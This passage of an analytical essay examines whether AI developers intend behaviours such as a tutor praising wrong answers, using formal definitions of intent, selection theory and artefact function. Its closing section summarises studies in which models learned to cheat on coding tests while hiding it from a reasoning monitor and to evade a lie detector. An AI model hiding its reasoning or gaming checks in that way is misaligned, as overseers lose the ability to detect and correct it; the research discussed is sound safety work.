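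Their repair is to guarantee outcomes only in some circumstances. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, and let $\hat{\pi}$ be an alternative policy. $Y$ is a set of outcomes, and $W$ specifies the circumstances in which each of them is guaranteed. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value and $U$ for the agent's total utility. The main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$$

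The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative policy if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were fixed at what the agent's own policy would have produced. Neither $Y$ nor $W$ may include anything unnecessary. Nights when the user falls asleep anyway are excluded from $W$, because guaranteeing the outcome on those nights changes nothing. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in the agent's own view of the world, its decision causes that outcome.

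This version also handles the USED team that is 90% sure. It lets someone guarantee praise in the case where praise causes the ratings, and high ratings in the case where it doesn't. The rival then scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, which is above 8. With only one of the guarantees it would fall short, scoring 7.6 with the praise or 4.6 with the ratings. As the definition is worded, the team intends the praise in the case where praise causes the ratings, which seems right.

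Considering the circumstances also helps answer the USED team's excuse that it intended praise for every answer and that the wrong answers were the children's doing. If the rival model already praises right answers, guaranteeing praise after a right answer changes nothing, so only wrong answers remain in $W$. Compared with that rival, the team intended praise for wrong answers.

The calculation still depends on how someone divides the situation into variables, so it clarifies the problem of closeness but does not solve it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley stops because it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If it has one variable for both, that person intends the death too. They suggest using one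 variable when the person cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. For a tutoring team, that means using the distinctions the team made when it chose.

### Adding side effects that are nearly certain

None of these definitions counts the TOLERATED team's praise as intended, although English criminal law might. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds a definition to cover such cases. It applies to an agent who already intends some other result, and it uses a threshold $C$ between 0 and 1 for how sure the agent must be. The agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities, by the agent's own estimate, is greater than $C$:

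- the probability of the side effect, given the act;
- the probability of the side effect, given the act and the success of what the agent was trying to do.

The second condition covers unreliable plans. Ashton supposes that the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance has a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably survive, but he obliquely intends their deaths because they will die if his plan succeeds.

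The TOLERATED team meets the first condition if it is sure that its model will keep praising mistakes. To illustrate the second, suppose the team must shrink the model to fit on school tablets and thinks the model's patient manner has a 10% chance of surviving. It believes that high ratings and praise for mistakes will both survive if the manner does, and both disappear if it doesn't. The probability of praise is then only 10%, but it is 100% if the ratings are high. The team therefore obliquely intends the praise, even though it thinks the praise contributes nothing to the ratings. The UNNOTICED team meets neither condition because it assigns no probability to praise.

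This definition does not depend on what the agent wants, so it is easier to apply, but it also covers trivial things. Ashton notes that his bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, because shopping was the alternative. A team that keeps one candidate would likewise obliquely intend that the rejected candidates never reach a classroom.

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* contains a broader rule for direct intention. An agent who foresees a result counts as aiming at it if the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. Ashton calls this implicit aim and defends it as what courts do when they cannot know what a defendant was thinking. For example, someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny wanting to hurt them. The rule is too broad for model selection. The TOLERATED team could have released the rival, which was less likely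 to praise mistakes, so under this rule the team would directly intend the praise. Read literally, the rule also means that the bomber directly intends the passengers' deaths, which would leave few cases in the separate category of oblique intention.

*A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (2021) may better explain why people say that the TOLERATED team praised mistakes intentionally. According to the paper, people judge that someone did something intentionally to the extent that it depended causally on how much the person wanted it to happen, or wanted it not to. The TOLERATED team keeps its model because it dislikes the praise only enough to deduct 2 points. If it had disliked the praise enough to deduct 7, the model would have scored 3 and the rival would have won. So the praise reached pupils partly because the team did not dislike it enough. In UNNOTICED, stronger dislike of such praise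 would not have changed the choice, because the team did not know about the praise.

### Which alternatives to compare

Whether a result counts as intended can change with the reference set. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a philanthropist named Daniel values each school and each health clinic at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each has an overhead of 1, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. Daniel chooses the first, and it seems obvious that he intends to support both schools and clinics.

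The answer changes if the reference set includes the second programme. With 5 schools guaranteed, that programme is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which beats 8. Guaranteeing the schools is enough to make it the better choice, so Daniel does not intend to support the clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he gets 5 with the schools guaranteed, 4 with the clinics guaranteed and 9 with both. Doing nothing beats 8 only when both are guaranteed, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this second comparison here because people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing or with what others expect of them. They would sometimes add to the reference set the option that society regards as the moral one.

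A company that wants to deny an intention could use this freedom to choose a convenient reference set. Suppose the SOUGHT team had also rejected a candidate that praised mistakes but had ratings worth only 4. Compared with that candidate alone, the kept model differs only in its ratings, so the praise appears unintended. If the set also includes the candidate that corrects mistakes plainly, the praise counts as intended again. If all eight candidates praise mistakes, no comparison among them can show that the team intended the praise. The team might still have released the new tutor because it praised mistakes, instead of keeping an older one that corrected them. The reference set should therefore include every option the team seriously considered, including releasing nothing new, and anyone reporting the result should state which comparison it comes from.

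A related problem arises when a choice has several reasons, because the verdict on intention can depend on which alternative the chosen model is compared with. For example, a team might value its model's praise at 3 and its ratings at 10, and think that the ratings come from the model's jokes, not its praise. The model scores 13. A rival with ratings worth 4 and lower running costs worth another 4 scores 8. Guaranteeing the rival ratings of 10 raises its score to 14, so it wins and the praise counts as unintended. The company's old tutor has no praise, no cost advantage and ratings worth 0. Guaranteed praise raises its score to 3 and guaranteed ratings raise it to 10. It reaches 13 only with both, so on this comparison the team intended the praise.

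Both answers make sense. The team replaced the old tutor partly because it wanted one that praised mistakes. But it would have preferred its model to the cheaper rival even without the praise, by 10 to 8. This resembles Peet's idea that people intend one thing rather than another, except that here the comparison changes which reasons affected the choice.

A team can also value the praise both for its own sake and as a means. Suppose it values praise at 3 and believes that praise produces the ratings. The kept model scores 13 and the rival 4. Guaranteed praise raises the rival's score to 13, but guaranteed ratings raise it only to 10. Praise alone is enough to match the kept model, so the test implies that the team does not intend the high ratings, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meet the same problem with a student who studies both for good grades and for the job they will bring.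 They add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the student values in the grades. The tutoring team needs a variable for the encouragement it thinks children get from praise. Encouragement and ratings are then both necessary to match the kept model, and the team intends the praise, the encouragement and the ratings.

### Teams that avoid finding out

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, Ashton explains, courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if that person knew it. This weakens the incentive a company might otherwise have not to look, given that the UNNOTICED team has no intention about praise. US prosecutors have used the doctrine against company officers who delegated work to subordinates to avoid blame for breaking environmental law.

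One could copy the courts by replacing the team's beliefs with the ones it should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this when they measure blame. If a doctor gives a patient a harmful drug that he believes is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings, they would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned after reading them. Their degree of blame starts from how much more likely the act made the bad result than an alternative would have, and it decreases if the alternative would have been a greater burden on the agent. The UNNOTICED team's blame is 0 by its own beliefs, under which keeping the model made praise no more likely. Its blame is 1, the maximum, by the beliefs it would have had after a proper test, before any reduction for burden.

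The same replacement works badly for intention. If the UNNOTICED team had known about the praise, it would have become one of the other three, depending on what it thought about the praise and its effects, and there may be no fact about what it would have thought. It is better to judge blame by what the team should have known and intention by what it actually believed.

Most teams that avoid a test suspect something, though, so they assign it some probability. Suppose a team with the TOLERATED team's values thinks there is a 50% chance that its model praises mistakes, and skips the test that would show whether it does. The praise is still not a means, and at 50% it is not certain enough to be obliquely intended.

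But skipping the test was also a choice, and the same method applies to it. Suppose the team would have run the test if the result were guaranteed to stay hidden from it. Then it skipped the test to stay ignorant, so it intended its ignorance. That is a serious finding against a company, but it is different from finding that the company intended the praise.

### Finding out what a team believed

All these calculations use a team's beliefs and values, which outsiders cannot see. Ward and colleagues also offer a version of their definition that uses only behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice under every such guarantee and changes its choice only when the new one is strictly better.

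They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, usually at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent with the coin always there, then put the coin in front of it. The agent kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

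Someone could try this on a developer by offering its team a version of the rival model that also praises mistakes and is slightly cheaper to run. The USED team should switch to it, and the TOLERATED team should not. The offer has to come before anyone measures the new version's ratings, because after that both teams would make the same choice.

The offer can also change what it is supposed to measure. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Under the behavioural definition, this refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. But the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Similarly, asking the UNNOTICED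 team whether it would take a rival that "also" praises mistakes reveals that the team's own model does so. The team's answer will then show what it wants now rather than what it intended when it chose the model.

With enough choices of this kind, an observer could in principle work out the team's causal beliefs. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that if a person's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, those preferences fit some causal model together with probabilities and utilities, and they show when only one causal model fits. The basic evidence is indifference between two interventions. If a team values adding praise to the rival the same as adding praise and also setting its ratings high, it must think that the praise would bring the high ratings anyway. The USED team scores both options at 8, while the TOLERATED team scores them at 2 and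 8.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for judging an autonomous system's past decisions. The method first checks whether the system had enough control over the result, then calculates a score for how far its behaviour served the suspected aim. A high score is evidence of intention, and a low score is evidence against it. If the evidence is unclear, the method generates similar scenarios and examines what the system would have done in them. This is practical for software that can be run again, but less so for a team of people, who remember their first decision and know why they are being asked.

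For a company, predictions written down before a test are likely to be the best evidence. If engineers wrote that removing the praise would lower the ratings, and the company then left it in, the note supports USED. If they expected no effect, and the company left it in because nobody had time to remove it, that supports TOLERATED. When colleagues disagree, someone must also decide whose beliefs count as the company's.

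For some purposes, regulators don't need to decide whether a behaviour was intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes safeguards for research on deceptive AI that depend on the harm the research could do, whatever the researchers intend. That may be enough for choosing precautions, but it cannot test a company's claim that a behaviour was unintended.

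Sometimes there may be no definite answer because, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge, real agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities. For example, a tutoring team might have noticed the praise, disliked it and kept the model without considering whether the praise affected the ratings. It shares the values in USED and TOLERATED, but lacks the belief about the ratings that would place it in either case.

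## Which property a selection picks out, and whether that makes it a purpose

A tutoring team may have no opinion about whether praise for wrong answers raised the ratings, but someone could find out by experimenting with the models and the pupils, without asking the team. The answer matters because people often explain a model's behaviour by saying what its developers "selected for", which can mean either what the developers were looking for or whatever made the difference in their test.

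### A toy that sorts balls

In 1984 the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a toy to separate two meanings of "selection", and he describes it again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010). The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones, along with a stack of spaced disks whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. If you turn the toy upside down and shake it, all the balls collect at what is normally the top. If you then turn it upright and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

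The balls at the bottom are all green, but they fell through because they were small. A small red ball would also have fallen through, and a large green one would have stayed at the top. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there was selection *for* being small and only selection *of* green balls.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait in living things. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals with hearts did better than animals without them, so there was selection of both traits, but there was selection for pumping only, because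 the noise didn't help.

The same definitions work for candidate models if "the selector keeps it" replaces "it survives and reproduces". There is selection for a behaviour if the behaviour caused the selector to keep the model. There is only selection of the behaviour if the model has it but the selector kept the model for other reasons.

Experiments can tell the two apart. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can try the whisky without the ice, and then the ice in plain water. Geneticists do much the same with two genes that always occur together, by disabling one, then the other, then both. Suppose that the tutor the company kept praises wrong answers and also tells jokes, and that no other candidate does either. The company could build versions that lack one habit or both, and ask new pupils to rate them. The results might look like this:

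| Version of the tutor | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Praise and jokes | 4.6 |
| Praise without jokes | 4.6 |
| Jokes without praise | 3.9 |
| Neither | 3.9 |

Given these results, the ratings test selected for praise, and the jokes were selected only because they accompanied it. If users preferred HH, a version of GPT-4o, because it flattered them, then OpenAI's A/B test selected for flattery, whatever the company hoped to find.

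A further version could praise right answers only. If its rating stays at 4.6, pupils like praise in general, and the praise for wrong answers was a side effect of selecting for that. If the rating falls to 3.9, the higher rating came from praise after mistakes. The USED team's excuse that it needed only happy pupils was hard to assess because few teams write down their reasons so precisely. But the question of which praise caused the high rating has an answer even if nobody on the team distinguished the two kinds.

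Which property is selected for depends on the pupils as well as the model, just as whether a ball falls through the toy depends on the size of the holes as well as the ball. Adults revising for an exam might mark a tutor down for the same praise. The property selected for also depends on the rejected candidates. If all eight candidates praise wrong answers, the company has not selected for praise among them, because praise cannot explain why it kept one rather than another.

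### Breeding without a plan

If a company runs the same kind of test on every new version of a product, small effects can build up. Animal breeders have selected repeatedly in this way for centuries. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguishes two ways they change a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder works "with a distinct object in view", such as a new strain better than any in the country. Sheep breeders in Saxony, for example, put their merinos on a table and studied them like paintings three times, months apart, to choose the very best for breeding.

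Unconscious selection needs no such plan. A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best ones, with no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed. Darwin argues that doing this over centuries alters the breed anyway. He reports that the English pointer had changed greatly in the hundred years before he wrote, apparently through crosses with foxhounds. The breed came from Spain, but one of his informants had seen no native dog there like the English pointer.

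"Unconscious" here describes the change in the breed. The owner knows which dogs he is breeding from and why, but does not have the cumulative result in mind.

Darwin writes that once a plant variety is well established, seed-raisers stop picking out the best plants and simply pull up the "rogues", which deviate from the standard. This is very similar to discarding candidate models that fail a test. Any feature that the standard doesn't cover can stay in the seed-bed and spread.

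Traits also change together. Darwin says that pigeons with short beaks have small feet and pigeons with long beaks have large ones, so a fancier who breeds for beak length will also change the feet, perhaps without ever looking at them. Even when breeders do watch a trait, they may not foresee how it will develop. Darwin thinks it is usually wrong to say that anyone tried to make a fantail, a pigeon with a huge spread of tail feathers, because the first person to choose a bird with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" what its descendants would become.

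Darwin's most striking case comes from the agricultural writer William Youatt. Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess each kept a flock of Leicester sheep, bred purely from the stock of the breeder Robert Bakewell for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either owner of bringing in other blood, yet the two flocks came to look like quite different varieties. Darwin comments that the breeders could never have expected this result, or even wished for it.

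Darwin's story is stronger evidence about intention than about what caused the two flocks to differ. Each owner controlled only his own flock, so neither could plan a difference between the flocks. Darwin attributes the difference to selection, but he does not say what either man preferred in a sheep, and some of the difference could have come from chance.

A company could change its tutor in the same way. Suppose it trains each year's model from the last one and keeps whichever version pupils rate higher. Each new version praises mistakes more than the one before, but by too little for anyone to notice, and after ten years the tutor congratulates pupils on everything. The team intended each year to keep the more popular model, but it never intended to have a tutor like this. Even a team that noticed and welcomed each small increase, like the pigeon fancier, might never have intended the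 end result.

Darwin points out that nobody could recognise such slow changes in a breed without measurements or careful drawings made long before. A company that has saved its old models can compare the first with the tenth in an afternoon. The drift may still be unintended, but the company has less excuse than the breeders for not knowing about it.

### Whether selecting for something takes a mind

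The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that only a mind can select for one of two traits that always occur together. In *Against Darwinism*, he imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to be the ones with elaborate roots, which she may not know or care about. She is still selecting for market value and not for roots, because market value is what she has in mind.

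Natural selection has nothing in mind. Frogs snap at flies, and where small black specks are nearly always flies, a frog that snaps at specks eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor asks what could make it true that nature selected for one of these habits and not the other. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an organism's traits by natural selection, a biologist has to say which traits there was selection for.
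2. If two traits always occur together, the difference between selection for one and selection for the other depends on what would have happened if they had come apart.
3. Only two things could settle that: the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or general laws about which traits win.
4. Natural selection has no intentions, and there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the circumstances. Being green, for instance, may help an animal only if its background is green too.
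5. So the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

Sober replies that selection for a trait is a matter of causes. If pumping blood helped animals survive and thumping did not, there was selection for pumping, and this does not require a mind. Fodor's argument would imply that no trait ever causes better survival, but biologists have excellent evidence that some traits do. For example, resistance to the insecticide DDT helped agricultural pests survive.

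Sober adds that Fodor, who describes the toy as sorting round objects from square ones, had already conceded that its structure settles what would happen to a round object of another colour. But a structure is neither an intention nor a general law. If it can settle the matter in a toy, similar mechanisms can settle it in nature.

Sober also rejects the fourth step. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there are still laws of gravity. Biology has general results too. In a simple version of Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of sex ratios, where mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, there will be selection for producing daughters if males outnumber females.

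Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini also objected, in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, that what a device sorts for depends on its user. Their examples were a cook who sieves flour to get the smallest pieces and a prospector who pans for gold to get the largest. Sober agrees that someone has to say which end of the toy counts as winning, and so whether the balls succeed by being small or by being large. But the toy sorts them by size whichever end is chosen, and no choice of goal would make it sort them by colour.

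The same holds for a ratings test. The company decides that high ratings count as success, and it could even keep the least popular tutor instead, but it cannot decide what makes pupils give high ratings.

Sober has the better argument about natural selection, but Fodor's account of Granny still holds as an account of what she is trying to do. Developers also have something in mind when they test models, and some property of the models causes them to pass or fail, so someone who asks what the developers selected for could be asking about either. It is clearer to use "selection for" only for the causal fact and "the selector's aim" for what the selector has in mind.

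### When the aim and the test disagree

Suppose a team wants an AI tutor that explains things clearly. It has no direct measure of clarity, so it relies on pupils' ratings. Three of its eight candidates were trained on transcripts of patient human tutors. Those three explain clearly but also praise wrong answers, while the other five do neither. Pupils prefer the three, and the team keeps the most popular one, confident that pupils liked it for its clear explanations.

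Later, a researcher tests the two traits separately. A version of the model that explains clearly but doesn't praise wrong answers is rated as low as the five candidates that do neither. A version that gives muddled explanations but often praises wrong answers is rated as highly as the original. So the original's high ratings came entirely from the praise.

On Fodor's account of Granny, the team selected for clear teaching, because that is what it had in mind. On Sober's definition, there was selection for praise and only selection of clear teaching. The two answers predict different things. If the next batch contains a clear tutor that never praises mistakes and a muddled one that always does, the muddled one will do better on the same test, as Sober's answer predicts. If the team then discovers how badly its new tutor explains fractions, it will treat the choice as a failure and replace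 the test, perhaps with an examination for the pupils. Fodor's answer predicts this, since on his account the team was aiming at clarity.

Fodor thinks that Granny's aim also decides which flowers she would keep if the saleable ones had short roots. That is true only if she can tell which flowers will sell. The tutoring team cannot tell which models teach clearly, so it would keep the muddled one while still aiming for clarity. Fodor himself notes, while mocking the idea that Mother Nature has intentions, that intentions sometimes fail. If a selector can aim for one property and get another, there must be a fact about which property it selected that does not depend on its aim.

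This team got what it intended the first time, since its tutor does explain clearly. But that was luck, because a muddled tutor would have passed the team's test just as easily if it gave enough praise.

The four teams in the original example can come apart from their tests in the same way:

| Team | Did the team intend the praise? | Selection for praise, if praise raised the ratings | Selection for praise, if it did not |
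|---|---|---|---|
| SOUGHT | Yes, as an end | Yes | Yes |
| USED | Yes, as a means | Yes | No |
| TOLERATED | No, it foresaw the praise as a side effect | Yes | No |
| UNNOTICED | No | Yes | No |

In SOUGHT, the team's own judgement was part of the test. The team wanted the model to give praise, so the praise caused them to keep the model regardless of how the praise affected the ratings.

The USED team can be wrong about what pupils like. If the jokes rather than the praise earned the ratings, the team would have kept the model even without the praise. But it still intended the praise, because it was relying on it to keep the ratings up. So a team can intend a behaviour as a means even if the behaviour wasn't selected for.

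The TOLERATED and UNNOTICED teams show the reverse. If praise raised the ratings, both teams selected for it, although one thought it was useless and the other did not know about it. A record of choices that consistently favour praise is therefore evidence of selection for praise, but it is evidence that the team intended the praise only if something connects the praise to the team's reasons.

### What the praise is for

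Some philosophers would nevertheless say that the praise in UNNOTICED has a purpose. They hold that a feature is for whatever effect led to its selection, which is called its selected function. The heart's selected function is to pump blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. A stopped heart still has this function, which is why it counts as defective.

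Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, extends this view to things people make. She objects to the usual view that an artefact is for whatever its maker intended. A maker's goals can guide how the maker shapes the material, she argues, but it would take something like magic for the goals themselves to pass into the object. She thinks makers are often good guides to what a thing is for because they usually choose which versions to reproduce.

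She also argues from accidental inventions. Teflon came from a failed attempt to produce a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to treat malaria. Frank Epperson discovered popsicles when he left a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. In each case someone noticed that the result was useful, and people made more of it. Inventors can also be wrong about what their invention will mainly be used for. Thomas Edison expected people to use the phonograph for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. He included music almost as an afterthought and resisted it for years, but playing music became the phonograph's purpose.

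Eaton also rejects the idea that an artefact is for whatever people do with it. According to one survey, people use only one paper clip in ten to hold papers together. A fork that someone uses only to scrape pans is still a fork. A theory of function has to separate what a thing is supposed to do from what it happens to do, and she thinks a history of selection does this.

She uses domestic animals to connect organisms and tools. Hunters bred the Basset Hound to track small game, and its long ears helped trap scent. The ears also get little air, which makes them prone to infection, but no breeder kept the dogs for that reason. Breeders in the United States now keep the long ears mainly because people find them cute, so the same ears have a different function. Forks developed in a similar way, from two widely spaced prongs for carving and serving to four tines for carrying food to the mouth,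 as people kept the versions that worked better.

These cases show that the maker's original plan for a thing does not determine what it is for, but they leave open whether somebody, at some point, has to want the effect and choose the thing for it. Epperson did not intend the first popsicle, but whoever made the second one presumably did, and today's Basset breeders know that they are choosing long ears.

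Darwin's unconscious selection is a better example. He notes that English racehorses came to surpass their Arab ancestors in speed and size. Suppose that large hearts made some horses faster, and that breeders chose winners without ever thinking about hearts. Their choices would still have favoured large hearts because they made horses faster. On Eaton's account, a large heart in a modern racehorse would then have the function of helping it run fast, even if no breeder ever intended that.

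The praise in UNNOTICED is like that heart, provided it raised the ratings. It pleased pupils, the ratings rose, and the company kept the model. On this view, the praise is for pleasing pupils.

Accounts like Eaton's require copies of earlier successful versions. The tutors that pupils use meet this requirement even though the company selects only once, since they are copies of the tested model and exist because it did well. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, does not require copying. On his theory, a trait can get a function by helping its bearer last when others do not. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defends the further condition that the individuals must affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. The eight candidates meet this condition because the company will release only one, so each candidate's success lowers the others'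 chances.

### The brief and the fire escape

In *Function and forethought in design*, Bamford (2021) defends the traditional view that an artefact is for its intended use. His main example is the fire escape. New York began to require fireproof stairs for large tenements in 1860, and owners had to put them outside if there were none inside. Many of these escapes were so badly built that people could not get down them in a fire, and tenants used them to store belongings, dry washing and sleep outdoors. Bamford argues that they were still for escaping fires, because builders kept adding them to meet the building regulations and storing things on them was an offence.

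Some artefacts, such as the first vehicle to land on the moon, have a function before anyone has selected them. Others have functions they could never perform. Baldness lotions did not make hair grow, so hair growth cannot explain why people kept making them. They did not make men taller either, but only growing hair was their function, because their makers and buyers intended them to do that.

Bamford's deeper complaint is that theories modelled on biology leave out forethought. Natural selection favours spines because of what they did for past porcupines, whereas people reproduce a tool because of what they expect it to do. If a country is about to go metric, the fact that imperial carpenter's rules have worked very well is no reason to make more of them.

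Testing does not remove the need for forethought. Françoise Longy argued that prototypes get functions from the tests they pass, as when one design for a car airbag trigger beats its rivals in a crash laboratory. Bamford asks why anyone would put it through that test unless it was already meant to trigger an airbag. The winner may not even go into production, since a rival may be cheaper to install. The same reasoning applies to the seven rejected tutors. If a model became a tutor only by winning, those seven would have had no purpose, although the company built each of them to teach mathematics.

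On Bamford's account, an artefact's function is to meet the requirements in its design brief under the conditions the brief sets out. A brief may be vague, incomplete or largely implied. An Australian consumer regulator, for example, expects products to do "all the things someone would normally expect them to do". The tutoring company's brief doesn't mention praise, but it implies that a model meant to help pupils learn should not say that a half plus a third is two fifths.

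Bamford also asks designers to deal with effects they expect but do not want. Train passengers put their feet on the seats and children jump on them, so a designer who foresees this should choose seats that are tougher or less bouncy. By this standard, the TOLERATED team has done its job badly, because it knew about the praise and did nothing to control it, even though it never intended it.

Bamford had earlier attacked the picture of design that makes selection look important. In a 2004 book, Tim Lewens modelled the making of artefacts on evolution. In this model, a maker draws on a culture's resources to produce candidate solutions S1, S2 and S3, and never considers other possibilities, S4 to S6. The maker then applies criteria that rule out S2 and S3, and S1 becomes the finished artefact.

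In *Representational and Realised Design*, Bamford (2010) objects that designers usually choose between drawings or models of a thing, not between finished things. They have to imagine how each design would perform, and they can be wrong. Designers of old racing cars, for example, added tapered tails to reduce drag, but the tails didn't reduce it. Architects also rarely complete several rival designs and then pick one. An architect who prefers an L-shaped house to a C-shaped one rules out every C-shaped house before anyone has designed it. And designers help define the problem they solve. Jørn Utzon saw that people around Sydney Harbour would look down on the roof of his opera house, so he treated the roof as a fifth façade, which many other entrants in the design competition apparently did not do.

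These objections show that Lewens's model fits architecture poorly, but it fits accept-or-reject selection rather well. Bamford himself names photography as a craft where people produce many finished candidates and choose one or two. A company that trains eight tutors works in a similar way, because its candidates are finished models that real pupils try.

This limits where Bamford's defence of forethought applies. The architect knows what she is giving up when she rejects the C-shaped plan, but the tutoring team accepts or rejects whole models without having seen most of their behaviour, and two models can pass the same test for different internal reasons. The team thought ahead about the brief, the training recipes and the choice of test, but nobody had considered the praise in UNNOTICED.

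Bamford's point about problems still applies, however, because the team itself chose to treat pupils' ratings as a measure of good teaching. If praise raises ratings, that choice leads to selection for praise. This makes the team partly responsible for the result, but it does not mean that the team intended the praise, since it could have set up the test deliberately without knowing what the test would favour.

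### A function without an intention

Eaton and Bamford can both be right about what the UNNOTICED company's product is for if they are talking about different things. Bamford's account fits the tutor as a whole, which is for teaching because the company built it to teach, as were the seven rejected candidates. No brief called for the praise, but its effect on pupils explains why it is in the released product, so Eaton's account fits there.

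The two accounts set standards that can conflict. Suppose an engineer finds the praise a year after release and removes it. The change is a repair according to the brief, because children had been learning that their mistakes were correct, but according to the history of selection it breaks a feature that was working as it should. The company should follow the brief, since that is what it promised parents. But the engineer should expect the ratings to fall, because the selection history shows how much they depended on the praise.

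So a behaviour can have a selected function without anyone intending it. In UNNOTICED, praise has such a function if it raised the ratings. People's wants are still involved, because pupils enjoyed the praise and the company wanted high ratings. But pupils who enjoy a lesson need not be trying to shape the next tutor, and the company did not know what the pupils were enjoying.

Showing that the company's test favoured the tutor because it praised mistakes therefore doesn't show that the company intended the praise. The company can truthfully deny that intention, but calling the praise an accident would be misleading, because running the same test on similar candidates would probably lead it to choose another tutor that praises mistakes.

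## How much of a behaviour accept-or-reject decisions determine

A company that rejects AI tutors until one passes its test has some influence over the tutor it ends up with. That influence can be measured using probability theory, and depends on how often training produces a behaviour and how well the test detects it.

### Discarding failures until one passes

In 2025 Matt MacDermott published a worked example, which the 2026 forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. Developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers want it to have. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They pick an idea at random, train a model and test it. If the model fails, they discard it and try another idea.

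On average, 1,000 candidates would divide like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned, so discarding the failures raises the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of candidates pass, the developers need between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes.

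The same result follows from odds. Write $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test":

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

The odds that a candidate is aligned start at 1 to 9. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after a pass are 9 to 9, or 50%. MacDermott grants that real numbers could be much worse. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, the odds after a pass are 2 to 99, or about 2%. But in the original example, adding an equally good test that makes its mistakes independently would raise the chance to 90%, and finding a model that passes both tests would take about eleven attempts.

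### Training on the test instead

Developers could also put the test into training, by adding a penalty whenever the model fails it. MacDermott expects this to work much worse. He supposes that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is another with almost the same weights that is just as misaligned but passes. Training changes the weights in small steps, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to move to that other model. The developers would then get a model that passes, but its chance of being aligned would still be about 10%, the same as with no test. He calls this likely but not proved, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

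He compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first person who manages it almost certainly speaks French. Bob advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster round the corner, and the first person to read it looks up the translation.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model on coding tasks. The training used a monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a plan to make the tests pass without writing code that worked. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning.

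In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label the training data for language models. Under some conditions, the models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. But they became honest when the detector was sufficiently accurate or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough.

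### Candidates that fail together

MacDermott's 50% depends on each new idea having an independent 10% chance of working. Commenters on his post objected that real ideas aren't independent, because the same people think of them and train the models on much the same data, so perhaps nearly all of the ideas work or nearly none do.

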